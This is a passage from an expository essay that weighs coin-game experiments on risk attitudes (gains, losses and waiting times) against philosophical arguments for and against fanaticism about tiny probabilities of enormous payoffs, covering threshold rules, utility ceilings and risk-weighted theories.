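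A simpler explanation of the urn experiments is that people dislike gambles with many stages. This would make long games less appealing, whether positive or negative, whereas alternation bias should make long negative games more appealing. Kaivanto and Kroll used only gains, where both explanations predict the same preference. Offering a negative game once with a coin and once with an urn would distinguish between them.

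### Risk aversion that depends on the scale

Ordinary risk aversion explains both refusals without any mistake about probabilities. A risk-averse person refuses the long positive games because the spread of outcomes outweighs the 25-cent profit, and refuses the negative games because they offer no profit. Cox and colleagues accept that, of the conjectures they consider, only risk aversion fits the games. They object that it conflicts with the risk-seeking choices on the waiting-time list.

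But utility may curve one way for waits of up to an hour and another way for waits of eight hours. Suppose the badness of a wait for one person grows as the number of minutes raised to the power 0.8, so each extra minute matters a little less than the one before. That person would switch in row 4 of the list, the most common choice. If the same curve held for longer waits, they would also accept the nine-toss game from a 10-minute base.

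If the curve steepens after the first hour, so that every later minute is about twice as bad as the sixtieth minute, the same person refuses the nine-toss game. This modest assumption removes the contradiction between the list and the longest games, and Cox and colleagues have no data that rule it out.

Most players refused the five-toss game, which is harder to explain this way. With a 10-minute base, every possible wait is under an hour, so the steeper part of the curve makes no difference and the person above should accept. Overweighting of small probabilities predicts a refusal, so this result supports it as an explanation of the waiting data.

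For money, risk aversion does not easily explain why some students accepted the one-toss negative game. With only a euro at stake, they may have been curious or indifferent.

### The worst outcome and the answer sheet

Subjects may also have focused mainly on the largest possible loss. In the positive games, this is the fee, which rises from 0.75 to 8.75 euros. In the negative games, the largest loss rises much faster, from 1 euro to 503. A person who refuses any game in which they could lose more than some fixed amount would therefore accept the short games and reject the long ones in both experiments.

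The waiting-time list counts against the extreme version of this rule. Someone who cared only about the worst possible wait would choose the safer lottery in every row but the last, but most students switched much earlier. A limit above an hour would fit their choices, but not the refusals of the five-toss game from a 10-minute base. The experimenters did not ask subjects in any of the experiments what they had paid attention to.

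The ascending order of the nine games could also explain the choices, equally well for gains and losses. Neugebauer's auctions in Granada are a partial test of this, because each student saw only one game. Bids were still far below expected value, with a median of 1.10 euros for a game worth 3 euros on average and 2 euros for one worth 6. So low valuations of games with gains do not depend on seeing a list of games. There is no comparable test for losses.

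## What the results mean for bets with tiny probabilities and huge payoffs

The refusals in the 2019 paper do not contradict expected value maximization, the rule that the St. Petersburg game became famous for challenging. Someone who maximizes expected value is indifferent to the negative games and could accept or refuse them. The students were clearly not answering at random. If the 25 students with a 45-minute base wait had each tossed a coin to decide about the seven-toss game, the chance of 24 or more refusals would have been less than one in a million. But a person can maximize expected value and still let a dislike of risk break ties.

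Only the refusals of positive games, published in 2009, conflict with expected value. Refusing a game gave up 25 cents on average, and so did refusing all nine, because only one of the nine answers counted. To gain that 25 cents on average in the nine-toss game, a subject had to pay 8.75 euros for a prize that would be 4 euros or less about three quarters of the time. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would refuse that game unless they owned more than about 1,665 euros. Cox and colleagues correctly concluded that their data are significantly inconsistent with expected value theory, but the data fit the theory Bernoulli proposed to replace it.

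The smallest probability in any of the games was 1 in 512, but philosophers who worry about expected value consider much smaller ones. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a charity with a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. That is about the chance of a fair coin landing tails 86 times in a row. The charity saves 10 lives on average, so maximizing expected value means choosing it over one that is certain to save a single person.

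### Fanaticism and the argument for it

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, a large enough payoff at that probability is better than the sure good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with 2,000 dollars. The donor can either buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

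Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) includes losses in its definition of fanaticism: however bad an outcome is, a minuscule risk of some far greater disaster is worse. Whether a refusal in the experiments fits fanaticism therefore depends on the game. People who refuse a long positive game pass up a small chance of a large gain, as an opponent of fanaticism would, while those who refuse a long negative game give up a likely gain to avoid a small chance of a large loss, as a fanatic would.

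Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable a payoff can be. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present another argument for fanaticism, which does not assume expected value theory. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

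The same thing happens with larger steps. Suppose an option is certain to save one life, and each trade multiplies the number of lives saved by ten but cuts the probability of success by 1 per cent of its current value.

| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 10^100 |
| 459 | 0.99% | 10^459 |
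| 621 | just under 1 in 512 | 10^621 |
| 1,375 | just under 1 in a million | 10^1,375 |

After 459 trades, a guaranteed rescue has become a less than 1 in 100 chance of an immense one. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last option is better than the first. The trades can continue until the probability is as small as one likes, so these assumptions lead to fanaticism.

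The argument needs only transitivity and a premise Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, that a large enough increase in a payoff can make up for a slight cut in its probability. This premise is much weaker than expected value theory, under which each trade is worth making if the payoff grows by a little over 1 per cent. It also allows for a good deal of caution. A person whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives accepts the first 99 trades in the table, is indifferent to the hundredth and refuses the rest, but would accept those too if the payoffs grew faster, just as Menger's larger prizes brought the St. Petersburg paradox back.

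One can deny the premise, and Wilkinson grants that some readers will find this easier than accepting fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas make denying it harder with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. They change the raffle so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This is surely an improvement, since at worst the raffle saves one life fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After a thousand changes the smaller number is zero, which leaves a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Anyone who says that no payoff could compensate for the drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent must deny that every change is an improvement, or else reject transitivity.

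### Ways to resist the argument

A ceiling on utility stops the trades. If no rescue can be worth more than saving a million people, the sixth trade reaches the ceiling, and the seventh only lowers the chance of success. But a ceiling also leads to extreme caution at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. The second increases the happy life to 10^80 years and the misery by one second. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the extra second outweighs all the additional years.

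A ceiling also makes the value of an act depend on events that the act cannot affect. If the ceiling applies to the total good in the world, the value of helping someone today depends on how much good there has already been, including in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth dollar or apple may be worth less than the first, but he sees no reason why this should be true of a hundredth life.

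Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, as Bradley Monton proposed in 2019. But every outcome may be below the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards, in which each order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them is certain to occur. To avoid this problem, Beckstead and Thomas change the rule so that it ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties.

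The repaired rule still treats probabilities just below the threshold very differently from those just above it. Creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher. The rule also doesn't exclude all long shots. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a payoff with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 still counts, so if value has no limit, a large enough payoff at that probability beats any sure good.

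Monton would ignore tiny probabilities because we only live once. Maximizing expected value works if someone can repeat a bet until the results average out, but nobody lives long enough to do this with bets that are extremely unlikely to win. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but not for moral choices, because many people make moral choices and the results average out across all of them.

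This reply works only if an enormous number of people bet. If eight billion people each made one bet every second for a billion years, they would make about 2.5 × 10^26 bets. At odds of 1 in 10^26 they could expect two or three wins, but at 1 in 10^100 they would almost certainly have none. Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough if their bets were independent. But success in his example depends partly on the structure of the universe, which is the same for every donor, so if one donor's bet fails for that reason, they all do.

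For cautious people, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant, and bad outcomes more. A chance p of a payoff, with nothing otherwise, gets a weight of r(p), which might be p². With that weighting, long shots are less attractive, but a cautious person would still accept the trades. After 459 of them, the chance of winning is 0.99 per cent and its weight is about 1 in 10,000, but the payoff has grown by a factor of 10^459. To avoid fanaticism, the theory needs either a ceiling on utility or a weight of zero for sufficiently small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that Buchak is committed to such a cut-off, whereas Beckstead and Thomas read her as suggesting one without endorsing it.

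A mild version of Buchak's theory fits the choices in the money games well. Suppose r(p) is p^1.1 and every euro counts equally. A person with these preferences accepts the positive games with one to three tosses and refuses the six longer ones. They value the negative games at −7 cents for one toss, −15 cents for three and −64 cents for nine, so they refuse them all, but the shortest ones only narrowly. The theory does not explain the risk-seeking choices on the waiting-time list, but it shows that someone can refuse the long coin games and still be a fanatic. If utility has no ceiling, this person would give up any sure good for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff.

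The coin games could hardly test for fanaticism, which concerns what happens when the probability stays fixed and the payoff grows without limit. In these games, each additional toss doubles the largest prize but also halves its probability. Someone who rejects a doubled prize at half the probability might still accept a prize ten times as large at 99 per cent of the probability.

### Money, minutes and lives

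Defenders of fanaticism could dismiss people's reluctance to take long shots as a result of how they value money. If additional euros are worth less and less, a small chance of 512 euros is worth less than it seems, and we can't infer anything from people's reluctance about goods such as lives saved, where each unit may count as much as the last.

The waiting-time games are weak evidence that people can be cautious about gambles for reasons other than the diminishing value of money. The games involved no money, yet refusals still rose with the number of tosses. A diminishing value of minutes can't explain the refusals either, because if each extra minute mattered less than the one before, the games would have been more attractive.

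However, minutes of one's own time are also a poor stand-in for lives. Each extra minute of waiting may be worse than the one before, especially once the wait is long enough to ruin the day, while the thousandth person saved has as much to gain as the first. The students were deciding only for themselves, too.

Donations to charity are closer to the philosophers' cases. For *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) recruited 1,506 people in the United Kingdom. Participants earned 75 pence, and most then chose between two real charities that could receive some or all of it. One was very likely to succeed in its work, like a soup kitchen, and the other had only a small chance, like a group trying to prevent nuclear war. Attitudes to risk did not predict the choice, although the researchers had expected people who dislike risk to favour the safer charity.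 Skill with numbers, optimism and empathy did not predict it either. Further tests indicated that these effects were absent or negligible.

If the caution behind the coin-game refusals also governed how people treat chances of helping others, the people who avoided risk elsewhere in the study should have avoided the risky charities. They didn't, which counts somewhat against using the refusals as a guide to charitable choices. The study doesn't test fanaticism, though. Some of the odds were hard to put into numbers, so donors may have disagreed about how unlikely the risky charities were to succeed. With only pennies at stake, donors' feelings about the cause could also easily have mattered more than the odds.

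### Whether people sensibly ignore tiny chances

Students' refusals of the negative games suggest that they did not ignore tiny probabilities in the coin games. If they had ignored the rare long runs of tails, they would have found the long negative games attractive. The results therefore also do not support the conclusion that people sensibly ignore tiny probabilities and that theories of rational choice should do the same.

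Other studies have found people ignoring small risks. Wilkinson cites one in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one. In the coin games, the answer sheet listed every outcome up to 512 euros or minutes, which may have made the rare losses hard to overlook. Whether people ignore a small probability seems to depend on how it is presented, so their behaviour does not provide a fixed threshold for use in a theory.

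The experiments also have no bearing on much lower thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Even an accurate description of how people treat such probabilities would not settle how it is rational to treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection to Buffon, who defended his threshold of 1 in 10,000 by observing that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next day. That observation does not show that anyone ought to ignore these probabilities unless we also assume that such everyday reactions are rational.

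### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson thinks this should count very little against it, because people handle probabilities badly. Besides the studies on insurance and surgery, he cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Someone who cannot grasp the difference between those chances will also be a poor judge of a 1 in 10^26 chance. Beckstead and Thomas add that people cannot picture the enormous payoffs either, and that such an offer naturally makes them suspect a trick.

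The coin-game results weaken part of this explanation. The students who refused long negative games were evidently not rounding small probabilities down to zero, so that error cannot explain every cautious choice. They may have made the opposite error and given the rare losses too much weight. Their reasons are unknown, so their refusals could reflect either a mistake or a defensible dislike of risk.

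Considered judgements are better evidence than quick answers on a form. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) accepts that first reactions to small probabilities are unreliable, but argues that convictions against fanaticism become stronger on reflection. Barrett's example is an unlimited St. Petersburg game that creates happy lives instead of paying money.

Beckstead and Thomas explain why such a game is a problem for fanatics. Suppose one of two such games has already ended and created some number of lives. Whatever that number is, a person who values lives equally and maximizes their expected number would prefer the game that is still to come. Yet the two games were equally good before either began. Fanatics who reject expected utility theory face the same difficulty. They must either accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results, or deny that a gamble is at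 least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. This objection does not depend on anyone's skill with probabilities, so neither the psychological research nor the coin-game choices can undermine it.
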